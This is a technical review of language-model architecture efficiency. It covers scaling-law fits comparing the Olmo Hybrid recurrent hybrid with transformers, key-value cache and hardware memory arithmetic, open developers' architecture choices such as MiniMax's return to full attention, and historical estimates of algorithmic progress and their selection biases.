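Merrill and colleagues measured how hybrids scale by training a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a 3-to-1 hybrid at each of seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. All used the same data and optimizer settings. The researchers recorded each model's loss at five points in training, between 10 and 160 tokens per parameter. Before each measurement, they lowered the learning rate to zero over a short stretch, and afterward they resumed the main run. This gave 35 losses per design, each averaged over 11 collections of text.

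They fitted these losses with the formula from the Chinchilla study:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss. The $A$ term is the error that more parameters $N$ would remove, and the $B$ term is the error that more training tokens $D$ would remove.

A fit with all five constants free gave exponents of $\alpha = 0.252$ and $\beta = 0.213$ for the transformer, and 0.226 and 0.219 for the hybrid. The uncertainty is much larger than these differences. For example, the 95% interval for the transformer's $\alpha$ runs from 0.14 to 0.34. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the two architectures' exponents differ.

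To compare the other constants more precisely, the researchers fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every design and refitted the rest. The hybrid's $B$ was then 83.7 and the transformer's 94.9, with intervals that don't overlap. The differences in $A$ and $E$ were too small to be conclusive.

The hybrid's 12% lower $B$ translates into a large saving in tokens. If two designs have the same $E$ and $A$, they reach equal loss when $B/D^{\beta}$ is equal, so the number of tokens needed is proportional to $B^{1/\beta}$. The transformer would then need $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}$, or 1.77, times as many tokens as the hybrid. The expressivity theory predicts this kind of fixed-factor improvement, but the fit can't show that expressivity is the cause.

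### Why the projected saving grows with model size

Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid's token saving rises from 1.32 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.89 times at 70 billion. This looks inconsistent with equal exponents. It isn't, because the projection keeps the target loss at 2.474 and changes only the model size. Solving the formula for $D$ gives

$$D = \left(\frac{B}{L^{*} - E - A/N^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

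where $L^{*}$ is the target. The denominator is the error that limited data may still cause once the floor and the limited size of the model have taken their share.

The fit with shared exponents has $E = 1.569$ and $A = 71.8$ for the transformer, and $E = 1.597$ and $A = 70.1$ for the hybrid. The first three columns of results below use these values. The last column is the published projection from the free fit.

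| Parameters | Error left for data, transformer | Error left for data, hybrid | Token saving with shared exponents | Published saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.153 | 0.143 | 1.3 | 1.32 (0.67–4.02) |
| 3 billion | 0.315 | 0.301 | 1.4 | 1.57 (1.11–2.50) |
| 7 billion | 0.415 | 0.399 | 1.5 | 1.68 (0.91–3.47) |
| 70 billion | 0.610 | 0.589 | 1.5 | 1.89 (0.71–5.81) |

At 1 billion parameters, both designs have floors just below the target, and the hybrid's slightly higher floor makes its gap to the target 7% smaller than the transformer's. This cancels much of the benefit of its lower $B$. At 70 billion parameters, both gaps are much wider and the hybrid's is only 3% smaller, so more of the benefit remains. The saving therefore grows with model size even though the two designs have the same exponents. With shared exponents it levels off at about 1.5, and the steeper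 rise in the published figures depends on small differences between the freely fitted constants. Of the published savings in the table, only the one at 3 billion parameters has an interval that excludes 1 (no saving).

A saving that grows with model size at a fixed loss does not imply a compute-equivalent gain that grows with compute. Merrill and colleagues also predict the loss each design reaches with the best use of a compute budget. At $10^{20}$ FLOP, the predicted loss is 2.78 for the transformer and 2.71 for the hybrid. By interpolation between budgets, the transformer needs roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times as much compute to match the hybrid, and this ratio is about the same at $10^{18}$ FLOP as at $10^{22}$. The hybrid's lead is statistically clear up to $10^{20}$ FLOP. The measurements end at about $10^{21}$ FLOP, and beyond that the uncertainty intervals for the lead include zero.

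This gain is small beside the transformer's measured gain of 7.9 over the LSTM, and there is little sign that it grows.

### Two models with 7 billion parameters

The researchers then trained a full-size hybrid, Olmo Hybrid, with 7.0 billion parameters on about 6 trillion tokens. Its training was similar to that of Olmo 3, a transformer with 6.8 billion parameters. Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and matched its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, with 49% fewer. These savings correspond to compute-efficiency gains of about 1.5x and 2.0x. On six other benchmarks, the token savings ranged from 19% to 58%.

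The 49% therefore applies to only one exam. The 35% is a better guide to general efficiency because loss is averaged over every token in a large sample of text. The fit with shared exponents also gives a figure close to 35% at this size for an easier target.

At the end of the main training stage, the hybrid was ahead on maths and multiple-choice questions, but it scored 17.1 on code against Olmo 3's 19.6 and was slightly behind on general question answering. After a further stage on selected data, it led in all five areas. However, the hybrid's version of that stage differed from Olmo 3's. It used the data mixture prepared for the larger Olmo 3 32B and a doubled batch size, and the final model merged two separate runs. The comparison at the end of the main stage is better controlled, though the researchers made small changes to the training settings there too. Each design had only one full-size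 run, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary by chance.

Olmo Hybrid's headline gain on long texts also comes from two changes, its architecture and a newer method of adapting the model to long texts. On RULER at 64,000 tokens, the transformer Olmo 3 scored 70.9 and Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0, but the hybrid scored 76.9 when it used Olmo 3's method. The architecture alone therefore accounts for about 6 of the 14 points. Its share could be larger, since Merrill and colleagues think the newer method works partly because the model is a hybrid. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher than the hybrid whichever method the hybrid used.

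The full-size runs also test the scaling laws. The fit with shared exponents gives the transformer a lower loss floor, so it predicts that the transformer would eventually catch up with the hybrid. For models with 7 billion parameters, this would happen at about 8 trillion tokens, and the two should be almost level after 6 trillion. The hybrid finished with a loss of 2.14 and the transformer, Olmo 3, with 2.17, close to the free fit's predictions of 2.14 and 2.16. This is some evidence that the hybrid's lead lasts longer than the fit with shared exponents suggests, but a difference of 0.03 between single runs is not conclusive.

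The hybrid's advantage partly disappeared when the researchers turned the models into assistants, using training data and methods developed for Olmo 3. The hybrid kept its lead on knowledge tests, but on the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard mathematics competition, it scored 10.2 after the last training stage, compared with 20.4 for Olmo 3. The researchers suspect that the data and methods don't suit the hybrid, and they found its results unusually sensitive to software settings. Unequal tuning favors the transformer here, though it may have favored the newer design in the xLSTM study.

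### A study that finds no difference in loss

In June 2026, Qiao, Xu and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the open-source group OpenBMB challenged the idea that recurrent layers improve language modelling. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* compared an ordinary transformer with six variants in which every second layer used less compute. Three variants used sliding-window attention, with windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. The other three used linear recurrent layers (Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet).

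They trained each design at four sizes, from 71 to 217 million parameters, on sequences of 16,000 tokens, and fitted a scaling law to the losses. They then extended the curves to 665 million parameters, where all seven gave nearly the same loss. To check this projection, they trained the transformer and the smallest-window variant at that size.

This result may conflict less with that of Merrill and colleagues than it seems to. Qiao and colleagues trained every model on at least 100 tokens per parameter, not counting embeddings, and up to 1,000. With that much data, a lower data coefficient reduces loss very little. For a model of this size, the Olmo fit with shared exponents predicts that the hybrid's loss would be only 0.04 lower than the transformer's at 100 tokens per parameter and 0.02 lower at 1,000. A gap that small is easy to miss on a graph. The two studies also used different data.

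The designs differed more on long texts, where Qiao and colleagues used a version of perplexity that measures how well a model handles distant information. With little training, the variants' scores varied widely, and the one with the 2,048-token window did worst. With more training, all approached the transformer's level.

The researchers traced this pattern to the attention layers. In a trained model, they restricted either the full-attention layers or the layers that use less compute to about the last 2,048 tokens. Restricting the full-attention layers greatly worsened the long-text measure, but restricting the lower-compute layers barely changed it, even when these were recurrent layers that could in principle carry information from much further back. Lee and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3.5 similarly found that attention did most of the retrieval.

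The layers that use less compute do affect how soon the full-attention layers learn to retrieve. A window of 2,048 tokens already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers improve predictions only slightly by using earlier tokens, and they learn to do so slowly. With a window of 128 tokens, the model needs the full-attention layers from the start of training. Qiao and colleagues call this effect "Large-Window Laziness". In their larger models, removing the position signal from the full-attention layers of the 128-token variant raised its RULER score at 16,000 tokens from 46.1 to 52.9, while the ordinary transformer scored 47.2.

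That variant has no recurrent layers, so it is a transformer that uses less compute. If its success carries over to large models, some of the efficiency of hybrids comes from using less full attention, which doesn't require recurrence. The Olmo comparison suggests that recurrence itself helps, because Olmo 3 already uses sliding windows in three-quarters of its layers and replacing them with Gated DeltaNet still lowered the loss. But Olmo 3's window is 4,096 tokens, and large windows like this slowed learning in the smaller study. A full-size comparison of Olmo Hybrid with a transformer that uses much smaller windows would help to separate the two explanations.

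### Mixture of experts as a change within the transformer

A mixture of experts replaces a large feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and leaves attention unchanged. For each token, a small network called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model can therefore have many more parameters without more arithmetic per token. Its training compute is roughly $6 \times$ active parameters $\times$ tokens, where active parameters are those used for each token. Because the method doesn't involve attention, developers can add experts to hybrids as easily as to transformers.

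Evaluations by Merrill and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the gain. Kimi Linear, a hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 48 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. Like Olmo Hybrid, it has three recurrent layers of the DeltaNet family for each attention layer and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Its training used $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, compared with $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ for Olmo Hybrid. It still scored higher on maths (68.5 against 55.1) and science questions (77.5 against 70.0), but lower on code and non-science questions. If the experts were the only difference between the models, the gain on maths and science would be at least a factor of 2.6.

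The two developers also used different data. Two models from the chip company NVIDIA, both of which combine Mamba-2 with attention, allow a comparison within one organisation. Nemotron 3 Nano, which uses experts, took $5.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, and the older Nemotron-H, which doesn't, took $7.2 \times 10^{23}$. The newer model was clearly better on code, science and general questions, which implies a compute-efficiency gain of at least 1.3 times. But it also trained on 10 trillion more tokens, and its data may have been better, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experts either.

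Both figures measure FLOP and don't account for how efficiently the chips are used. Merrill and colleagues cite an estimate that mixture-of-experts models train at only about 50% to 80% of the efficiency of an ordinary model. In chip time, a 2.6-fold gain would then shrink to between 1.3-fold and 2.1-fold, and a 1.3-fold gain could disappear.

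## Evidence from hardware and from the models developers build

FLOP counts leave out the time chips spend waiting for data. This waiting helps explain why the transformer displaced the LSTM, and why many developers have since removed full attention from most of their models' layers.

### Why equal FLOP can take unequal time

A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers it has fetched from memory, and AI chips calculate much faster than they fetch. Hardware utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic rate that a program achieves. It depends largely on arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory.

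A hypothetical chip that can do 1,000 trillion FLOP per second and move 3 trillion bytes per second needs an intensity of at least 333 FLOP per byte to be fully utilised. At an intensity of 1, its utilisation is 0.3%.

Suppose a layer multiplies each token's vector of 4,096 numbers by a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. The matrix occupies 33.6 million bytes, and the multiplication takes 33.6 million FLOP per token. If the chip handles one token at a time, it fetches the whole matrix for every token, and the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte. If it handles 8,192 tokens together, it fetches the matrix once, and the intensity rises to about 1,600, even counting the vectors that move in and out.

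A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text together in this way. An LSTM can't, but it can work on many texts side by side, taking the first token of each, then the second, and so on. With 512 texts, its intensity is about 410, which is enough to keep one chip busy. The trouble starts when developers spread the work over many chips to finish sooner. The table shows how long the multiplication takes for 512 texts of 8,192 tokens each:

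| Design | One chip with 512 texts | 64 chips with 8 texts each |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.14 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| LSTM | 0.14 seconds | 0.09 seconds |

With 64 chips, the transformer finishes 64 times faster, but the LSTM finishes only 1.5 times faster because each chip fetches the matrix for only eight tokens at a time. The example ignores communication between chips and assumes the chip refetches the matrix at every step, which clever programming can sometimes avoid. Even without refetching, the LSTM has to take its 8,192 steps in order. Even a small modern model trains on hundreds of chips. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid*, the 7-billion-parameter hybrid trained on 512.

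For a developer with many chips, the transformer therefore probably cut training time relative to the LSTM by a larger factor than the 7.9 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in FLOP.

Linear recurrent layers avoid most of this problem. Ai2 reports that Olmo Hybrid trained at about the same speed as Olmo 3, the comparable transformer. But good speed depends on specialised programs. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba wrote its own program for Gated DeltaNet. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that this program runs two to three times as fast as an existing one when the model makes predictions, and about twice as fast when training works out how to adjust the parameters. Many linear designs have low arithmetic intensity even in training.

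A recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid uses fewer FLOP than full attention on texts longer than about 400 tokens. But *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear attention layers became faster than full attention only at about 8,000 tokens. The two figures come from different layers, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how much time memory traffic and less mature software add.

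Moving data between chips takes time too, especially in a mixture of experts, where a token's vector must often travel to an expert on another chip. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calculates that its larger model does 6,144 FLOP of expert work for each byte it sends. A chip with a peak rate of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second could therefore transfer data while it computes, with no added delay, if its connection carried at least 163 billion bytes per second. DeepSeek's program for overlapping computation and data transfer ran general workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives, without any change to the model.

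### Generating text and the key-value cache

A transformer generates text one token at a time, so it loses the advantage of parallel processing. For each token, a model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each has to fetch 14 billion bytes and perform about 14 billion FLOP. On the hypothetical chip, fetching takes 4.7 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.014 milliseconds. The chip can therefore produce at most about 210 tokens per second for one user, using 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

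Developers raise utilisation by serving many users at once. With 100 users, the chip fetches the parameters once and uses them for 100 tokens, so the intensity rises to about 100. However, each user's text also has its own store of keys and values, known as the key-value cache. Its size per token is

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

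where the 2 stands for one key and one value. MiniMax-M2, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, has 62 layers with 8 key-value heads each, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). With 128 numbers per head, a common size, and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes $2 \times 62 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 253{,}952$ bytes per token. A text of 192,000 tokens, about the longest M2 accepts, needs 49 GB.

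M2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 9.8 billion parameters per token, or about 20 GB at the same precision. At full length, it has to fetch about 2.5 times as much cache as parameters for every token it generates. Serving more users at once doesn't reduce the cache fetched per token, since each user has a separate cache. In M2, six query heads share each key and value, so attention does only about 6 FLOP per byte of cache, no matter how many users the chip serves.

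*Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) identifies memory capacity as the usual limit on generation, because the cache grows with every token and every simultaneous request. A chip with room for 98 GB of cache could serve only two M2 users at full context length.

### What FlashAttention and smaller caches save

FlashAttention reduces memory traffic during training and prompt processing. At 32,768 tokens, each attention head compares 537 million pairs, so writing the scores to memory at 2 bytes each takes more than 1 GB per head. FlashAttention avoids this by computing the scores in small blocks inside the chip. For each token, it keeps a running sum of the exponentiated scores and a running weighted sum of the values, then divides the weighted sum by the sum of the exponentiated scores. The output is the same as ordinary attention's, and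 the arithmetic still grows as $n^2$ for $n$ tokens, but the memory grows only as $n$.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that FlashAttention and two other refinements together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5 in a model with 165 million parameters. FlashAttention can contribute to this gain only if compute is measured in chip time rather than FLOP. The same experiments showed no training gain from multi-query attention, in which all the heads of a layer share one set of keys and values. Its benefit is a smaller cache, which matters a great deal in large models but little in small ones.

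Grouped-query attention is a milder version, in which several query heads share each key and value. M2 has 48 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so its cache is a sixth of the size it would otherwise be. Without sharing, the cache for a text of 192,000 tokens would take up 293 GB.

Latent attention stores one short vector per token, from which the layer can reconstruct the keys and values for all its heads. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) estimates that in Ring-2.5-1T, an open hybrid model, this makes the cache about 4.5 times smaller than grouped-query attention would. Only one layer in eight uses attention, which shrinks the cache by another factor of about 8, for a total reduction of roughly 36 times.

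DeepSeek has reduced the cache further while keeping attention in every layer. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4 merge the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry, and a small scoring network selects the most relevant entries for each new token. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and use all the entries. Every layer also keeps a short window of recent tokens uncompressed. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with 1 million tokens of context, the cache is about 2% of the size that a common form of grouped-query attention would need. The larger V4 model does 27% as much arithmetic per generated token as its predecessor, V3.2.

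The scoring network still compares each token with every compressed entry before it, so total arithmetic grows quadratically, but with a much smaller constant. This is compatible with Alman and Yu's theorem, which holds regardless of constant factors.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor that shares cache entries between layers and stores them at 4 bits per number. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, while that of DeepSeek's first model took about 389,000, or 437 times as much. For a million tokens, the new cache takes 0.9 GB instead of 389 GB. Arithmetic per generated token rises by only a quarter as the text grows from 4,000 to 1 million tokens, though DeepSeek counts each low-precision operation as a fraction of a full one.

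### What developers of open models have chosen

The table covers leading open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The entries for Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Nemotron come from *HySparse* (2026), and the layer counts for Kimi K3 come from *Kimi K3*, a guide by the makers of SGLang, software for running language models.

| Model | Developer | Layers that move information between tokens |
|---|---|---|
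| Gemma 3 | Google | Sliding-window and full attention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Sliding-window and full attention |
| Nemotron family | NVIDIA | Mamba and attention |
| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | Full attention in all 62 layers |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | Sliding-window and full attention |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Compressed attention, plus a sliding window |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 69 recurrent layers and 24 latent-attention layers |
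| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | Three Gated DeltaNet layers to one attention layer |

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the most common share of full-attention layers in 2026 was about one in four. A hybrid with this ratio needs only about a quarter of the usual cache. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three teams reached this ratio independently.

To test its choice, the Qwen team trained three mixture-of-experts models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, on 480 billion tokens. One used full attention in every layer. The other two kept full attention in every fourth layer and replaced it in the rest, one with a 128-token sliding window and the other with Gated DeltaNet. Their average scores on nine benchmarks were 49.9 for full attention, 51.2 with sliding windows and 53.8 with Gated DeltaNet.

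This result bears on whether hybrids gain from recurrence or only from using less full attention. About a third of the improvement came with the small windows and the rest with Gated DeltaNet. The test included only one model of each kind, and the Qwen team warns that it doesn't isolate the cause of each improvement. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored lowest of the three models on one of the two coding benchmarks.

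Qwen3.8-Flash-Next used roughly a ninth of the training FLOP of an earlier Qwen3.5 flagship and beat it on 8 of 14 benchmarks. The Qwen3.5 generation already combined Gated DeltaNet with attention, so this saving can't come from the switch to a hybrid. In the final stages of pretraining, the developers replaced the new model's full-attention layers with sparse attention, which selects blocks of earlier tokens. At 1 million tokens, this made the attention step 4.9 times faster during generation.

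Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, shows that developers will use recurrent layers in very large models. In its launch post, Kimi (2026) claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the previous model, K2. But that figure is the combined effect of the recurrent layers, sparser experts, new connections between layers and better training data.

K3's recurrent layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a version of Gated DeltaNet that fades each row of the memory matrix at its own rate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered loss by about 0.02 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Olmo Hybrid's final loss was 0.03 lower than Olmo 3's. The two comparisons used different data, but the choice of recurrent layer may matter almost as much as the choice between a hybrid and a transformer.

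Developers also cite longer context as a reason for adopting hybrids. The developers of the Korean model Solar Open 2 switched to a hybrid and extended the model's usable context from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax went the other way. Its earlier MiniMax-Text-01 mixed full attention with a linear design called Lightning Attention, while M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

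The earlier hybrid had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. MiniMax developed proxy tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but Sun doubted that those tests would predict performance at still larger scales. He also considered the software for linear attention immature.

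MiniMax published no scores for the linear hybrid's weakness. Its published measurements compare full attention with a sliding-window hybrid at M2's size:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
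| Fixing software, after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Retail customer service, after fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Telecom customer service, after fine-tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |

MiniMax found that the hybrid did about as well on short texts and much worse on some long ones. Qwen's comparison should therefore be read with caution, because its nine benchmarks mostly use short prompts, and a hybrid could lead on all of them and still have this weakness.

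MiniMax's test also had a flaw that may have hurt the hybrid. The company took a model already trained with full attention and changed its layers during further training. Sun thinks attention heads learn to retrieve information early in training and can hardly adjust afterwards. A hybrid trained from the start might learn differently. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that sliding-window hybrids matched or beat full attention when heads could learn to give little weight to any token. Sun denies that the lack of this option explains MiniMax's result.

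Other problems appear only late in development, as Sun warned. Qiao and colleagues improved a small model's handling of long texts by removing the position signal from its full-attention layers. The Qwen team tried the same change and saw little difference in pretraining, but after the later stages of training, the model much more often failed to stop writing.

Full attention had a substantial drawback because it produced more cache data. *Prefill-as-a-Service* compares how much cache data a server produces per second while reading a 32,000-token prompt. This rate matters when other machines generate the answer, because the data must be sent to them. MiniMax-M2.5, from the same series as M2, produced 13 times as much as MiMo-V2-Flash. MiniMax has since announced a form of sparse attention for its next series, M3, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse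 attention mechanism*.

### What nobody outside knows about closed models

The survey leaves out the strongest models. Moonshot AI concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose parameters are private. Outsiders don't know whether such models use attention in every layer, how they compress their caches or how many parameters they have. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a member of the Olmo team puts the chance that one of the three leading closed models uses recurrent layers at about 50%, but calls this a total guess. The designs of gpt-oss and Gemma 3 are weak evidence about the closed models, because OpenAI and Google may build their flagships differently.

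### Efficiency or a hardware lottery

Developers' choices are some evidence of efficiency, because developers spend heavily on training, test alternatives first and compete on price. MiniMax kept full attention although it made the model more expensive to run, which suggests the company saw a loss of quality in the alternatives. Qwen and Moonshot AI adopted recurrent layers although they had to write new software for them, so developers are not simply copying the standard design.

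But a design can also win because it happens to suit existing chips and software. The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. Software for running language models is a clear example. *KVBuffer* (2026) notes that the software's main speed-ups were designed primarily for attention and its cache.

One of these is prefix caching. When a user continues a conversation, the server reuses the stored keys and values for the earlier text instead of processing it again. The server can cut off an attention cache at any token, but a recurrent memory blends all the earlier tokens together, so the server has to save copies at suitable points. Moonshot AI had to build a new version of prefix caching for K3. The company charges \$3.00 per million tokens of new input and \$0.30 for cached input, and reports that over 90% of input in coding work comes from the cache.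 At 90%, the average price is \$0.57, so without prefix caching customers would pay about five times as much for input.

Olmo Hybrid shows how weak software can cancel an architecture's compute savings. Its smaller cache should have reduced the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because the model generates a lot of text during this stage of training. But the available software gave unreliable results unless the team turned off some of its optimisations. Interconnects reports that, with these slower settings, reinforcement learning took more compute for the hybrid than for the ordinary transformer, even though that transformer doesn't use grouped-query attention. The writer expected a fix to take three to six months.

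The hardware lottery can't explain the transformer's whole advantage over the LSTM, because the transformer also needed fewer FLOP in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, and FLOP counts don't depend on chip speed. It better explains full attention's long lead over newer recurrent designs, which need about as many FLOP as transformers or somewhat fewer. New software may also be getting easier to write. Moonshot AI says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip programs.

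As software for recurrent layers improves, the share of full attention in new models should fall well below a quarter if immature software was the main obstacle. The share should stay roughly where it is if full attention is useful enough to justify its extra compute, because faster software can't recover details that a fixed-size memory has lost. So far, leading developers have moved away from using full attention in every layer, but every model in the survey keeps some layers that can draw on the whole text. This fits a mixed explanation, in which developers used full attention in most layers because of habit and immature software, and still use it in the rest because it is useful.

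A more direct test would be to train a full-attention model and a recurrent hybrid from scratch on the same data, at M2's size, and compare their multi-hop reasoning over long texts. If the hybrid did worse, the speed of its software could not be the reason.

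## Historical estimates of how much progress came from the architecture

Training experiments compare a few designs under controlled conditions. Researchers have also used a decade of published models to estimate how much less compute later models needed for the same performance. These historical estimates cover far more models than the LSTM experiments, and much larger ones, but the models were not chosen to make the comparison fair.

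### How published models reveal a rate of progress

The best-known estimate dates from 2024, when a team led by Epoch AI collected data on about 230 language models published since 2012. The data included each model's parameter count, number of training tokens, publication date and perplexity on a standard collection of text, either from Wikipedia or the older Penn Treebank.

The team started from the Chinchilla formula for loss and assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year:

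$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here $Y$ is the year of publication, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The preferred formula omits the irreducible loss, which couldn't be estimated precisely from the data.

The coefficients that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the study imply $a = 0.06$ and $b = 0.90$, so a model published one year later can reach the same loss with 6% fewer parameters and 59% fewer tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so the compute needed falls by 62% a year, or by half every 8.7 months. Almost all the measured progress is therefore in data efficiency. The formula can't separate improvements in how methods use data from improvements in the data itself.

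The final version gives a halving time of 6.1 months with the preferred formula. Across all the formulas the team tried, the median is 7.5 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. At the median, efficiency improves about 3× a year, which compounds to about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. The team calls this extrapolation naive and notes that nothing in its dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×. At the slow end of the interval, the gain over the same nine years would be 28×.

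In an older method that doesn't use a formula, researchers pick a level of performance and track how much compute models need to reach it. The result depends heavily on the level they pick. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute that image classifiers need halves every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, but every 0.67 months for 88%. As *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains, fitting a formula averages over such levels, but it takes a lot of data and assumes a particular form of scaling law.

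### Why the transformer's measured share was modest

To isolate the transformer's contribution, the Epoch AI team added a factor to the formula that scales the predicted loss of the dataset's 103 transformers but not of the other 127 models, which were mostly recurrent networks. In the best fit, this factor lowered the transformers' predicted loss by 5.4%. Because loss falls slowly with compute in this formula, an older design would need 9.6 times as much compute to make up the difference (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). The team equates this with about 23% of the total gain from algorithms, or nearly two years of progress.

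The compute estimate depends heavily on how fast loss falls with compute. If loss fell twice as fast, the same 5.4% difference in loss would correspond to a compute factor of only $\sqrt{9.6}$, or 3.1.

Using a constant also assumes that the transformer's advantage hardly depends on scale. The estimate is 8.4 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 9.6 at $10^{25}$. If the advantage really grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, that growth will appear in the fit as an effect of something else, most likely publication year, because later models were usually larger too. The Epoch AI team tried formulas in which the scaling exponents change over time. These formulas predicted the data about as well as the preferred one, so the data don't show which is right.

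The team fitted only the non-transformer models to see whether progress continued without transformers, but the 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, which is too wide to be informative.

This study estimates a gain of 9.6× from the switch to the transformer, but Gundlach and colleagues cite its estimate as 60× and note that this is close to their own figure of 77×. The 60× seems to come from a result the study quotes from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. That comparison includes three years of other improvements, so it is weak support for a gain of 77× from the architecture alone.

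### Selection bias in the historical record

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the Epoch AI formula assumes all labs in a given year have equally good methods. But some labs have better methods than others, and labs decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

Suppose two laboratories release equally good models in the same year, one using excellent methods and 10 billion tokens, the other using poor methods and 100 billion tokens. If a fit ignores the difference in methods, ten times the data will appear to make no difference. Because datasets grew over the years, a fit that underestimates the effect of data will attribute some of that effect to the passage of time, and so overestimate progress in methods. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the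 fit will instead overestimate the effect of data and underestimate progress in methods.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the Epoch AI study. With true progress set at 45% a year, the fitted estimate was 93% when better methods tended to go with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to go with more (a correlation of 0.5). He warns against taking the exact estimates seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

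Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is actually too high. The Epoch AI fit gives a scaling exponent for data of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. The estimated rate is a yearly coefficient divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that most of its models lie in a range of compute where scaling laws with different exponents have similar slopes.

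A ninefold error in the rate is much more serious than a ninefold error in the total. Applied to the whole estimate, it would reduce the gain over nine years from 22,000× to $22{,}000^{1/9}$, or about 3×. That is probably too low, because Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a gain of more than 3×, even in very small models. But given this objection, the historical record alone is compatible with slow progress as well as fast.

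### The range of later estimates

In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated progress from test scores instead of perplexity. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so the researchers combined 38 of them into a single scale covering 179 models. They assumed that the score of model $m$ on test $b$ follows

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\left(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\right)$$

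where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 1.60 and an $\alpha_b$ of 1, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 would score 74%.

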